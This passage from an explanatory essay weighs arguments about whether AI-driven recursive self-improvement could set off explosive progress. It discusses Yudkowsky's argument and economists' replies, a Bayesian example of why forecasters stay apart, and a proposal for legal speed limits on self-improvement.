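- Narayanan and Kapoor's view would fail if companies built and deployed AI that could do nearly all human mental work within a few years.

Economists have since answered part of Yudkowsky's challenge. He thought that any curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had made slower than exponential progress. In Jones's equation, a growing human staff can keep progress exponential even on a curve steep enough to slow AI researchers with fixed computing power. But Yudkowsky's argument still holds for chips, his own example, because their estimated β of 0.2 is far too low to make the curve that steep.

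*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each view comes with its own assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose a sceptic gives a break a 5% chance and a believer gives it 60%. Both think a doubling in the pace of progress at AI companies is 1.5 times as likely if a break is coming as it is otherwise. When they see the doubling, the sceptic moves to 7% and the believer to 69%, which leaves them further apart.

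Stronger evidence would bring their estimates closer. Two years of accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power might be 25 times as likely if a break were coming as if it were not. Seeing this would raise the sceptic's estimate to 57% and the believer's to 97%. But they would have to agree on the factor of 25 beforehand, and a sceptic who expects a short growth spurt would choose a lower number.

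*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger studied each other's arguments for weeks and ended almost as far apart as they began. They disagreed more about the longer term than about the next few years, and they also disagreed about how readily the world changes. The project concerned the risk of catastrophe, not economic growth, but Hanson and Yudkowsky differ in much the same way.

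Governments might also prevent the observation that would settle the question. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that new laws include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If such limits worked, steady progress afterwards would not show that the feedback had been too weak to sustain itself.
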